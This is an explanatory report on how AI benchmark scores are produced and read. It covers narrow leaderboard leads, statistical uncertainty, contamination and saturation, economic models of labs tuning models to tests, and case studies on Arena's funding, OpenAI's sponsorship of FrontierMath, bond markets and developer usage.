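# Small benchmark gains and the measurement of progress in artificial intelligence

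## What a benchmark score is and when a small gain matters

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The tasks may be exam questions, math problems, software bugs to fix or office work. Companies publish their scores when they release a model, and outside groups rerun the tests and rank the results. The best models often have similar scores, and a new model may take first place by a point or less.

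On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released a language model, Claude Fable 5. About a week later the research group Epoch AI ranked it first of 198 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Fable 5 scored 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160, according to the news site ProPakistani. The site called the margin narrow but the result "still significant", because Anthropic had gone more than a year without the lead.

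Fable 5's lead looks less solid in Epoch AI's tables. Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so a model's score can change when other models' results are added. In a table from shortly after the announcement, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.29 to 161.00. In a later one, Fable 5 leads again, by 162.48 to 161.71. The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards, reported a gap of almost two points on 16 June. Each score also has an uncertainty interval, and the two models' intervals overlap almost entirely in both tables. In the earlier table, Fable 5's interval is about 158 to 169 and GPT-5.5 Pro's is 158 to 170. The later table gives 90% intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten, of 159 to 166 for Fable 5 and 159 to 165 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

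The headline number can't show whether Anthropic overtook OpenAI that month or whether the two companies had models of about the same ability and one had slightly luckier results.

### How a score comes about

The simplest kind of benchmark is a list of questions with known answers. The tester puts each question to the model through a harness, the software that sets the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the time allowed. A grading rule gives each answer a mark, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The score is the average mark, which for *n* questions with marks *x*₁ to *xₙ* is (*x*₁ + … + *xₙ*) / *n*. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a model that answers 160 correctly scores 80% and a model that answers 158 correctly scores 79%, so the one-point lead is a difference of two questions.

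People choose each of these ingredients, and their choices can change the score even when the model stays the same. For example, Anthropic had given Fable 5 safeguards that blocked some requests in sensitive areas. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that most outside evaluators got a refusal when a safeguard fired. They could then send the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or mark the task as failed. Some wanted a "pure" measure of Fable 5, while others wanted a "practical" measure of the product as customers would use it.

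Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, with a lead of more than seven points. It also recorded refusals or fallbacks in 9% of the tasks. Suppose that Opus 4.8 answered all of those tasks in its place and got a little under half of them right. Marking them all as failures would lower the score by about four points. This estimate is rough, but four points is more than many of the leads that companies announce.

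Comparisons are more reliable when one tester runs every model in the same harness, as Epoch AI did on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for Fable 5 on the hardest tier and about 75% for GPT-5.5, both at their maximum reasoning effort. Luck or a quirk of the set-up is much less likely to explain a gap of thirteen points than a gap of one.

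The averaging also hides differences in particular skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later took first place on the ECI with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Lee showed for Epoch AI, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, that Fable 5.1 led on software benchmarks alone, with 167 to Astra's 164. Someone choosing a programming assistant therefore had reason to consider Fable 5.1 despite its lower overall score.

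### From score to headline

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. Readers can easily overlook the gaps between scores, because first place looks the same whether the runner-up is thirteen points behind or a third of a point behind. A company whose model ranks first can call the model state-of-the-art, meaning that it has the best score so far on a benchmark. Anthropic launched Fable 5 as "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks of AI capability".

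The word "tested" matters there because the company chooses which tests to include in its announcement. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report. To reduce the effect of this, it also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model does well.

Claims tend to lose their qualifications when people repeat them. Five days after the launch, *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, ran under the headline claim that Anthropic's model had "dominated every benchmark". The article compared Fable 5 with a single rival, while Anthropic's claim covered the whole field, so "every" may have been right for that pair. But a reader who saw only the headline would have come away with a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

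The top position also changes hands quickly, so a company that reaches it has little time to advertise it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead lasted only a little over three months.

### How benchmarks came to steer the field

Benchmarks first appeared in the late 1950s, nearly vanished in the 1970s, and came back in the late 1980s, according to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In 1987 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a common test of automatic speech recognition, and the most advanced AI systems of the day did no better than "dumb" statistical methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), that result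 helped bring on an "AI winter", a long period of low interest and little funding. Around the same time a graduate student, David Aha, began to offer datasets for download in what became the UCI repository. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, describes how researchers came to use such collections: they split a dataset in two, trained programs on one part, and ranked them by their results on the other. Statisticians would have kept the second part hidden, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because, by the rules of statistics, they should not have worked.

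ImageNet made this habit central to the field. It was a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph, with a competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers, beat the other entries by a wide margin. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of how researchers fared in the upheaval that followed, treats AlexNet as the accepted starting point of deep learning, the method behind today's models. Leaderboard results then decided which ideas survived, and several older methods faded within a few years. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticisms, reports the view of the researchers Koch and Peterson that this happened partly because the tests favoured methods that improve reliably with more data and computing power. Koch and Peterson wrote that where only a record earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research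 choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Language models are now judged the same way, on new benchmarks for everything from specialist knowledge to general intelligence, and they solve these benchmarks about as fast as researchers can write them.

### Contamination, saturation and Goodhart's law

Public benchmarks, unlike those kept secret, are open to contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. For example, someone might post a hundred competition problems with worked solutions on a website, and a company might later train a model on web text that includes the site. The model may then answer those problems correctly because the solutions were in its training data. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the company may not know about it.

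Saturation is a different problem, in which the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. If an accountant and a mathematics professor take a school arithmetic test, both will get 99 or 100 out of 100, and a missing mark is more likely to reflect a careless slip than weaker mathematical ability. Epoch AI finds in its own data that models of widely different overall ability get similar scores once a benchmark is close to 100%. The same happens near zero, where the test is too hard for everyone. Saturation can happen quickly. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026, and that Fable 5 had reached 88% by June.

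A measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law. If a ministry ranks schools by exam results, teachers will drill past papers, and results can rise while the pupils understand no more than before. Hardt lists this among the standing objections to benchmarks, since they put competitive pressure on a statistical measurement. AI developers can similarly tune a model to the style of a well-known test. Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than makers of closed ones, so the real gap between the two groups may be wider than the gap in scores.

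### Overweighting, and three checks on a gain

A small gain can still matter, but people overweight it when they let it change their beliefs, or where they put money, more than the evidence warrants. This report calls that mistake "overweighting".

One model's true lead over another can be estimated from the measured lead *d*, the typical size *τ* of true gaps between rivals of this kind, and the typical error *σ* in a measured gap. If neither model was the favourite beforehand and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the best estimate of the true lead is *d* × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²). When true gaps and errors are both around two points, that comes to half of *d*. The best estimate from a one-point measured lead is then half a point, and even that is uncertain. Treating the full point as certain gives the result too much weight, while treating the lead as zero gives it too little.

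Small gains add up. Epoch AI's table of record-holders among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, starts in September 2024 and reaches Fable 5 after twelve new records. Three of those records raised the best score by less than a point, but together the twelve raised it by almost 26. That is more than the 20 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, from GPT-5, a leading model of August 2025. The trend over the period is 14 points a year, so one point is a little less than four weeks of ordinary progress. A gain of that size matters if it is real, but it is a poor reason to think that one company has left another behind.

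Whether it is there, and whether it matters, comes down to three checks.

*Is the gain larger than chance?* A score from a limited number of tasks carries a chance error, whose typical size is called the standard error. A lead much smaller than that is weak evidence that one model is better. Good testers report this. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis announced that Fable 5.1 had the highest scores it had measured on two tests of office work, and in the same sentence called the model "effectively tied" with Claude Opus 5. On one test the lead fell within the confidence interval. On the other it was 1,694 to 1,685 in Elo points, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The gains over the older Fable 5 were 130 and 122 points, which is stronger evidence of improvement. Scores also vary by chance because training involves random choices. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues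 for judging machine learning research by its ideas rather than its record scores, cites findings that this variation alone can exceed the gains researchers report.

*Does the gain survive a change in the test?* If one model is better at mathematics, it should stay ahead when someone rewords the problems, replaces them with new ones of the same kind or corrects the answer key. In 2026 an AI-assisted audit led Epoch AI to correct errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, and scores then jumped across the board, as the newsletter The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 13, 2026* (2026) reported. The old percentages were a very poor measure of what the models could do. The order of the models changed much less. Epoch AI's summary, which Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces, describes the rankings as "broadly similar" before and after. But rankings can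 be broadly similar even if models with close scores, which are the ones headlines compare, swap places.

*Does the gain predict something people want from the model?* A lead can pass the other two checks and fail this one. Imagine a model that beats its rivals at crossword puzzles by ten points, on every set of puzzles anyone tries. The gain is real and stable, but a hospital that wants help with patient records learns almost nothing from it. The missing property is called construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Broad indexes should do better than crosswords, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave Epoch AI's own work to the two models at the top of the ECI in November 2026, and even they fell short of the group's standard for an employee.

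## Economic models of why labs chase small gains

A law firm choosing between two leading language models can't directly observe which is better at legal work. It could try both for a month, but published benchmark scores are free, so it uses them to judge quality instead. Investors evaluating an AI lab also rely on these scores, because they often have little other information.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a benchmark score as *s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*, where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is systematic bias (for example, from contamination or tuning to the test), *ε* is chance error, and *B* is the benchmark's power to tell leading models apart. The public sees only *s*. As models saturate a benchmark or its tasks leak, *B* falls and the same score carries less information about *q*.

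A careful buyer would discount a small lead for these reasons, but a buyer who wants only one model gives the whole contract to one lab, however small its lead. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a lab earns a reward only if its model ranks first on a leaderboard. Under this rule, a lead of 0.1 points earns as much as a lead of ten. A lab that is half a point behind can therefore win the whole reward by gaining one point, which would earn nothing for a lab ten points behind. A lab may also compete for first place on several leaderboards, such as one for open-weight models only.

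### A worked example

Suppose labs A and B each have ten weeks left before releasing a model. A week spent on general quality adds 0.05 points to the benchmark score and makes the model worth $1 million more to its users, of which the lab collects $0.3 million in sales. A week of benchmark-specific tuning, such as training on exercises in the test's format, adds 0.20 points and does nothing for users. First place brings an extra $5 million in contracts and investment. If both labs spend all ten weeks on quality, A will score 81.3 and B will score 80.5.

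If A sticks to quality, B has these options, among others:

| Weeks B spends on tuning | B's score | B's place | B's income | Added value for B's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.50 | second | $3.0 million | $10 million |
| 5 | 81.25 | second | $1.5 million | $5 million |
| 6 | 81.40 | first | $6.2 million | $4 million |
| 10 | 82.00 | first | $5.0 million | $0 |

B does best with six weeks of tuning. The first five weeks only cost it money. The sixth adds a net 0.15 points, which puts B a tenth of a point ahead of A and raises its income by $4.7 million. B's users get less than half the improvement they could have had.

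Tuning is the better choice for B here because B can overtake A, and first place is worth more than the quality work B gives up. If A were two points ahead, ten weeks of tuning would still leave B in second place, so B would do better to spend all its time on quality. B would also do better to focus on quality if first place brought in only $1 million, because the six weeks of tuning cost it $1.8 million in sales. If contracts depended on the score itself, with no bonus for rank, tuning would pay only if each point brought in more than $2 million.

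### When both labs can tune

Lab A can respond with one week of tuning, which puts it back in the lead at 81.45. B then needs a seventh week, A needs a second, and so on until A has tuned for five weeks and scores 82.05. B can't reach that score even by tuning for all ten weeks, so it goes back to working on quality. A then no longer needs tuning to stay ahead, so it drops it too. Both labs are back where they started, and B again has a reason to tune for six weeks.

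Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) proved a general version of this in *Leaderboard Incentives*. In their game, each lab knows how good its rivals' models are, chooses how much to tune, and receives a reward for its rank minus the cost of tuning. If even one lab can pass the model directly above it for less than the higher rank is worth, the game has no Nash equilibrium in non-random choices. This means that whatever fixed amounts of tuning the labs choose, at least one lab could do better by changing its own amount while the others kept theirs.

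They also proved a more reassuring result, that if the contest does settle, no lab tunes at all and the models rank in order of true ability. The worry in this game is therefore an endless race, more than a stable ranking that is wrong. Labs race for first place when the winner takes everything, but if rewards fall gently from one rank to the next, each step up is worth little and tuning is less tempting at every rank.

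A model can overtake another on a benchmark with very little extra training. Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on exercises for Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. On the curves they fitted to the results, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each would be enough to change the ranking. They then considered a remedy called "tune-before-test", in which the tester gives every model the same preparation before scoring it. After 3,000 steps of shared preparation, changing the ranking would take at least another 384,668 steps. Their plotted training runs stop at 3,000 steps, so that figure is best read only as a sign that the number is very large. It is so much larger than 18 because the first few steps of tuning raise a score most.

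Scores in this game have no random error, which would weaken the incentive to tune. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) includes a version in which two equally strong labs compete for a prize and each score has some random error. An extra point improves a lab's chance of winning more when the labs are closer and the error is smaller. With a $5 million prize and a typical error of one point in each score, the paper's formula makes an extra point worth about $1.4 million. A week of tuning in the worked example would then bring in about $0.21 million and cost $0.3 million in sales, so neither lab would tune. If the tester halves the error, the same week brings in $0.42 million and tuning becomes profitable. More precise benchmarks are better for readers, but they can also make tuning more attractive to close rivals.

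### Influence over the test itself

Labs can also try to change the test. Esposito and Zhang write a lab's payoff as *R*(*s*) − *C*(*e*_q, *e*_b) − *κ*(*ℓ*). *R*(*s*) is the reward for the score, and *C* is the joint cost of effort on real quality, *e*_q, and benchmark-specific effort, *e*_b. *κ*(*ℓ*) is the cost of *ℓ*, the lab's effort to influence the benchmark's design. Such influence raises the weight of tasks on which the lab is already strong. In their model, labs gain more from it when more money or regulation depends on the score, and when the benchmark's designers are easier to sway.

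Esposito and Zhang think this happens more often through the choice of tasks than through tampering with a formula. A benchmark's owners decide which skills it includes and when to retire it, and a lab that is good at programming and weak at medicine gains if the next popular benchmark tests programming. They also argue that benchmark makers spend too little on validity because they capture only part of the value that a good test provides to everyone who relies on it.

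The payoff equation separates the two kinds of effort, but Esposito and Zhang never specify how much each kind raises the score, so they can't derive how a lab would divide its time or when it would favor tuning. The reward also depends on the score, so a lab earns nothing extra for passing another. The proposition about influence follows almost directly from the assumption that influence raises scores. It is plausible, but it describes an incentive and gives no evidence that labs act on it. The paper also has a commercial connection to its subject. Esposito is chief economist at micro1, which recruits experts to train and evaluate AI, and the paper calls for sustained investment in tests that depend on such experts.

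### A simulated market

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with far too many participants to describe in an equation. Six labs compete over 40 monthly rounds for 51 groups of customers, while a regulator, the press and four types of funder respond to events. In some runs the strategic decisions follow fixed rules, and in others language models play the labs, the funders and the regulator.

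Each lab has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out tasks independently). Benchmarks weight these abilities differently, and labs have to infer the weights from their scores. A lab's published score is its best result so far, so it never falls, even if it was due to luck. Scores influence which lab customers choose, but customers' satisfaction depends on the lab's true abilities and their own needs. Funders consider scores, market share, news coverage and safety incidents. A high score therefore brings in money for more development, and labs again decide what to develop partly based on the benchmarks.

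Dave and colleagues track the gap between a lab's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark. The gap appears when the benchmark's weights differ from what customers need and labs find that working towards the benchmark raises scores faster than working for customers. Labs don't have to be instructed to cheat for this to happen. However, Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves, putting more on reasoning and coding than customers wanted, and they acknowledge that assumptions like these partly define the gap.

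The researchers then replaced the public benchmarks with private ones. In the runs with language models, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical benchmark shows how a gap can widen. It mainly tested knowledge, but its private version gave more credit to reasoning, where the labs were stronger because the other benchmarks rewarded it. Scores rose with no added benefit to doctors. When the researchers included a test of specialist knowledge among the initial benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in the rule-based runs.

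This seems to weaken an argument that Truong, Wang and colleagues make in *Strategic Evaluation*. They proved that a fixed, public set of tasks can't reward a lab for work on anything outside it. If the tester instead draws tasks at random from a private pool, a lab that doesn't know which tasks are coming has a reason to train more broadly. The benefit fades as the lab sees more of the tasks, unless the tester keeps adding new kinds.

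But the two results are mostly about different things. In Truong and colleagues' model, secrecy changes what the lab trains for, whereas in the simulation, "private" mainly means that the test uses somewhat different weights. When Dave and colleagues rescored the same abilities under both sets of weights in the rule-based runs, the change in weights alone accounted for 93 to 96% of the change in the gap, so the labs had hardly altered what they built. The simulation is therefore a good warning that a private test can measure the wrong thing, but it is weak evidence about whether secrecy discourages tuning.

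### What the models can't measure

These models show that, under a few ordinary assumptions, honest and sensible labs could end up spending effort on gains of tenths of a point that users will never notice. Better conduct at the labs therefore wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

These models can't be used to determine how much effort labs put into chasing small gains. The worked example's result of six weeks out of ten depends on invented numbers. Chen and colleagues also had to assume a value for the higher rank when they calculated how much shared preparation would remove the incentive to tune. A real estimate would require knowing how much money first place is worth and how labs divide their staff and computing power, which outsiders mostly can't see. Dave and colleagues say their own simulation "predicts no real market."

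### When competition improves the models

A lab can also raise its score by building a better model. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study a contest in which this is the only way to do so. Each lab divides its investment among several skills, such as mathematics and coding. Its payoff is its average chance of beating a rival in a head-to-head comparison, minus the cost of the investment. That chance rises smoothly with ability, so passing the leader brings no sudden jump in payoff.

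Labs that turn investment into skill in similar ways can end up with similar models. Labs with different strengths may specialise. In one example with two labs and two skills, each lab is four times as productive as its rival in a different skill, and invests only in that skill. Overall performance can still converge, because each further investment brings a smaller improvement. If the labs that are behind can still improve with little investment, they catch up, and the leaders then have nearly equal scores even if no lab has gamed the benchmarks.

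Raman and colleagues compared this with ratings from Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. A lab that was ten rating points further behind in a category improved by about 4.8 points more in that category with its next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth shrank by 66%. Usage also became less concentrated on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The effective number of developers in use there, based on a standard measure of concentration, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

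These figures are consistent with real improvement but don't rule out tuning, although the usage data in particular are hard to explain by tuning alone. In the model, labs can raise their scores only by raising ability, but labs that tuned their answers to please Arena's voters could produce the same narrowing of ratings. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused the convergence. If they are right that labs are catching up, this also brings more labs within half a point of each other, where the prize for rank makes tuning worthwhile.

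Whether competition helps then depends heavily on the test. Tuning was the better strategy in the worked example because a week of it added 0.20 points, while a week of quality work added 0.05. If quality work had added 0.20 or more, neither lab would have tuned, and the same prize for first place would not have harmed users. A benchmark designer can make quality work raise scores more by giving more weight to tasks that matter to people.

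Haupt and colleagues worked out how much weight each task should get. For a single task, the weight is *v* = *xw*/(*x* + *rs*), where *w* is the task's value to society, *x* is how easily a lab can improve on it, *s* is the random variation in results, and *r* is the lab's dislike of risk. If *x* is 3 and *rs* is 1, the weight should be three quarters of *w*. Tasks with more random results should get less weight because a cautious lab won't invest much in an improvement that may not show up in its score.

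Haupt and colleagues applied the idea to a widely used set of older benchmarks, measuring value by what 1,500 workers wanted AI to get better at. Few of the tasks matched what the workers wanted, and the mathematics benchmarks matched especially poorly. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is narrow. It leaves out scientists, for example, who might have wanted AI to improve at mathematics.

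## How investors, buyers and researchers use benchmark scores

In the economic models, a lab that takes first place wins contracts and investment. This is hard to check against real behaviour because customers and investors seldom publish their reasons for choosing one lab over another. The clearest financial figures come from a company that produces rankings.

### Arena's customers and investors

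Arena, the website that ranks models by users' votes, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. A month later, before it had anything to sell, the company, then called LMArena, announced $100 million in seed funding led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm (LMArena, 2025).

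In September 2025 LMArena began selling AI Evaluations, a service for businesses, developers and the labs whose models it ranks. Buyers get test results based on users' feedback, plus samples of that feedback so they can check the results, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). The Information named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers.

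Arena's business grew quickly. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported in June that Arena's annualized revenue had reached $100 million, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported another funding round in October.

| Date | New investment | Valuation | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $0.6 billion | none |
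| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

Annualized revenue is the sales of a recent period scaled up to a year. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue doesn't recur as it would with a subscription. If the labs run fewer tests next year, Arena will earn less.

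Investors valued Arena at about 57 times its annualized revenue in January and at no more than 31 times in October. Revenue grew faster than the valuation, so rising sales could explain the whole increase in valuation, even if investors thought no more highly of leaderboards than before. Running a leaderboard also does not guarantee a viable business, as Yupp, another start-up that ranked models by users' votes, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million.

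When Arena announced its January funding, two Google models led its ranking and an xAI model was third, so paying customers held the top three places. The labs with the best models also tend to have the most money for testing, so this isn't evidence of favouritism. But Arena depends on income from the companies it judges. In 2025 LMArena promised to always be "neutral, open, community-driven". Outside researchers have disputed some of its policies, which Arena has defended.

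Labs may pay Arena to help them improve or test their models as well as to raise their rank, and the $100 million does not separate these purposes. Angelopoulos told reporters that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human feedback that labs use to refine their models. A lab might want such feedback even if nobody published a leaderboard. It can also use Arena to try out a model before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 under the codename "summit". But feedback from Arena's own voters is especially useful to a lab that wants to please those voters and rise in the ranking.

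The labs' advertising is better evidence that they value the ranking itself. The Next Web notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch models. They presumably expect the rankings to impress people.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the benchmark's core and owned them. It also had access to nearly all of the solutions, while its competitors had neither the problems nor the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

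The public knew none of this at the time. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its contract required OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role. It had asked for permission before the November launch but received it only ahead of OpenAI's next big announcement.

That announcement came on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI presented a new reasoning model, o3. It scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had scored above 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI compared the two numbers in a bar chart in its marketing material. Customers couldn't use o3 yet, so they had little besides such scores to judge it by. On the same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark with a sentence thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark".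 The sentence didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

Some of the mathematicians learned about OpenAI's role even later. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described how Epoch AI had told them to keep their problems secret, for instance by not discussing them over email. Many took this to mean that no AI company would see the problems. Several commenters said that some contributors would have refused to take part if they had known.

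Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post. "We made a mistake," he wrote, adding that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He said that the contract had prevented it from identifying the funder, and that it had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying. But the group's later statement shows that the contract allowed it to tell all of them that the sponsor was an AI company, so OpenAI's terms don't explain why many of them were told nothing.

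OpenAI's access also raised the question of whether it had affected o3's score. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed, only verbally, not to train models on the problems. Commenters urged him to get the promise in writing, but one of the contributing mathematicians doubted that this would help much, because outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

A lab that promises not to train on the problems could still use them to choose its methods, by testing many versions of a model on them during development and keeping whichever methods raised the score. Besiroglu pointed out that OpenAI employees had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out", meaning that the company kept it apart from development.

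Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no reason to deceive itself in its own tests. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that a set of such problems already existed, but Glazer said it was still in development. Epoch AI later described a planned set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

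Fifty problems are enough to check a claim this large, but almost useless for confirming a one-point lead. If a model can solve about a quarter of such problems, its score on 50 of them has a standard error of about six percentage points, so Epoch AI could easily distinguish it from a model that solves 2%.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has "exclusive access to a subset" of it, and links to a conflict of interest statement, so readers can take OpenAI's access into account.

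People who saw the bar chart in December had no way of knowing that OpenAI owned the test on which it was announcing a record. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) overstates the problem when it argues that conduct like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch AI was always free to publish results that embarrassed its funder.

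The case shows that a leading lab thought a hard benchmark was worth funding and a high score on it worth advertising. It is weaker evidence about small gains, because o3 beat the previous record by 23 points.

### Bond markets and model releases

Researchers can use financial markets to study reactions to AI without asking anyone for their reasons. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at yields on US government bonds around the dates when five labs released major models in 2023 and 2024. A bond's yield is the annual return that a buyer gets at its current price.

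AI could affect yields through people's willingness to save. Someone who expects AI to make everyone much richer, or to kill everyone, has less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer a higher return to attract money. If a new model makes either outcome seem more likely, yields should go up.

Yields on long-term bonds fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points between 15 trading days before a release and 15 trading days after it. In the simplest version of the researchers' theory, this means that investors came to expect slower economic growth, or thought that both extreme outcomes were less likely, or some of each.

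Bond yields change all the time, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the fall with the average changes around 5,000 random sets of trading days. For bonds of 10, 20 and 30 years, only 2 to 3% of the random sets had a change as extreme as the one around the real releases. When they looked at only five days on each side, at least 11% did, which is too many to rule out chance with any confidence.

There are other reasons for caution. The movements in yields around model releases were of ordinary size, though more of them than usual were downward, whereas the researchers had expected unusually large movements in both directions. The fall also began about seven trading days before the release. Some outside experts get early access to models, so news may have leaked, but an unrelated cause could produce the same pattern.

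The releases also came close together, with three between 3 November and 6 December 2023, so a single fall in the bond market could have counted towards all three. Andrews and Farboodi did get similar results using the median change, which depends less on a few extreme cases. They also compared the releases with other events that might move bond prices, such as central bank meetings, inflation reports and technology companies' earnings, and none of these explained the fall.

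Even if the effect is real, it concerns model releases, not benchmark gains. Andrews and Farboodi list 18 models released on 17 dates, and their main chart averages 15 events. Their method needs 15 trading days on each side of a release, which would exclude the last two dates in December 2024. Each remaining date counts equally, whether the new model was GPT-4 or a modest update such as Claude 2.1. The calculation uses no benchmark scores, although the researchers chose labs that had models near the top of Arena's leaderboard in June 2025.

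Investors also learn much more from a release than a benchmark score, including the model's price, what it can do and how quickly its maker is moving. To find the effect of a benchmark gain, researchers would have to compare releases that brought large gains with releases that brought small ones and allow for what investors had already expected, and fifteen dates are far too few for that.

Government bond yields are also a poor guide to the value of a particular lab. Andrews and Farboodi note that shares in AI companies could rise even while investors expect little extra growth, for example because AI lets companies replace workers at slightly lower cost. A lab could therefore become more valuable after a record score without any change in bond yields.

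### What developers choose on OpenRouter

Usage data come closer to actual purchases. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens (words or pieces of words) software developers send through each of its hundreds of models per day. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected these figures from 11 January to 11 April 2025 to study what happened when three new models arrived.

Developers quickly adopted all three, and usage settled within a few weeks. This fits the idea that developers follow news about better models. But a model didn't need high benchmark scores to become widely used. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but set no benchmark records, and its usage soon passed that of every model Fradkin had picked for comparison.

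Benchmark scores and prices don't fully explain which models developers use. Developers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, including in two popular programming tools, Cline and Roo Code. Yet Gemini scored 72.9% on the programming benchmark Aider polyglot, compared with 60.4% for Claude without its extended reasoning mode, and cost $1.25 per million tokens, compared with $3 for Claude.

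Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better at programming in ways the benchmark missed, that its brand may have attracted people, or that the tools may have worked more smoothly with it. Timing and limited access may also be part of the explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 25 March, so the data cover less than three weeks of its use. At first OpenRouter offered only a free experimental version with limits on how much each developer could use, so some developers may have wanted more of it than they could get.

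Developers also showed loyalty to Claude. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped, while usage of other companies' models didn't visibly change. After the two Gemini releases, Fradkin saw no clear drop in any of the comparison models, which suggests that much of the new usage was additional rather than drawn from those models.

Many applications also used several models at once. Cline's users favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet but sent a good deal of work to Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek and others. When customers divide their work this way, a lab that leads a benchmark by half a point doesn't get all of it, so labs should be less tempted to tune their models for benchmarks.

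However, OpenRouter is only a small part of the market. At the end of the period its users were spending a little over $200,000 a day, and many of them wanted help with programming or conversations with fictional characters. They can switch models with very little effort, whereas a hospital or bank that signs a long contract with one supplier can't easily try the alternatives, so it may rely much more on published scores. Fradkin's data also leave out people who use ChatGPT and similar products directly. All three models are now old, so the particular preferences have surely changed.

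### How researchers choose models

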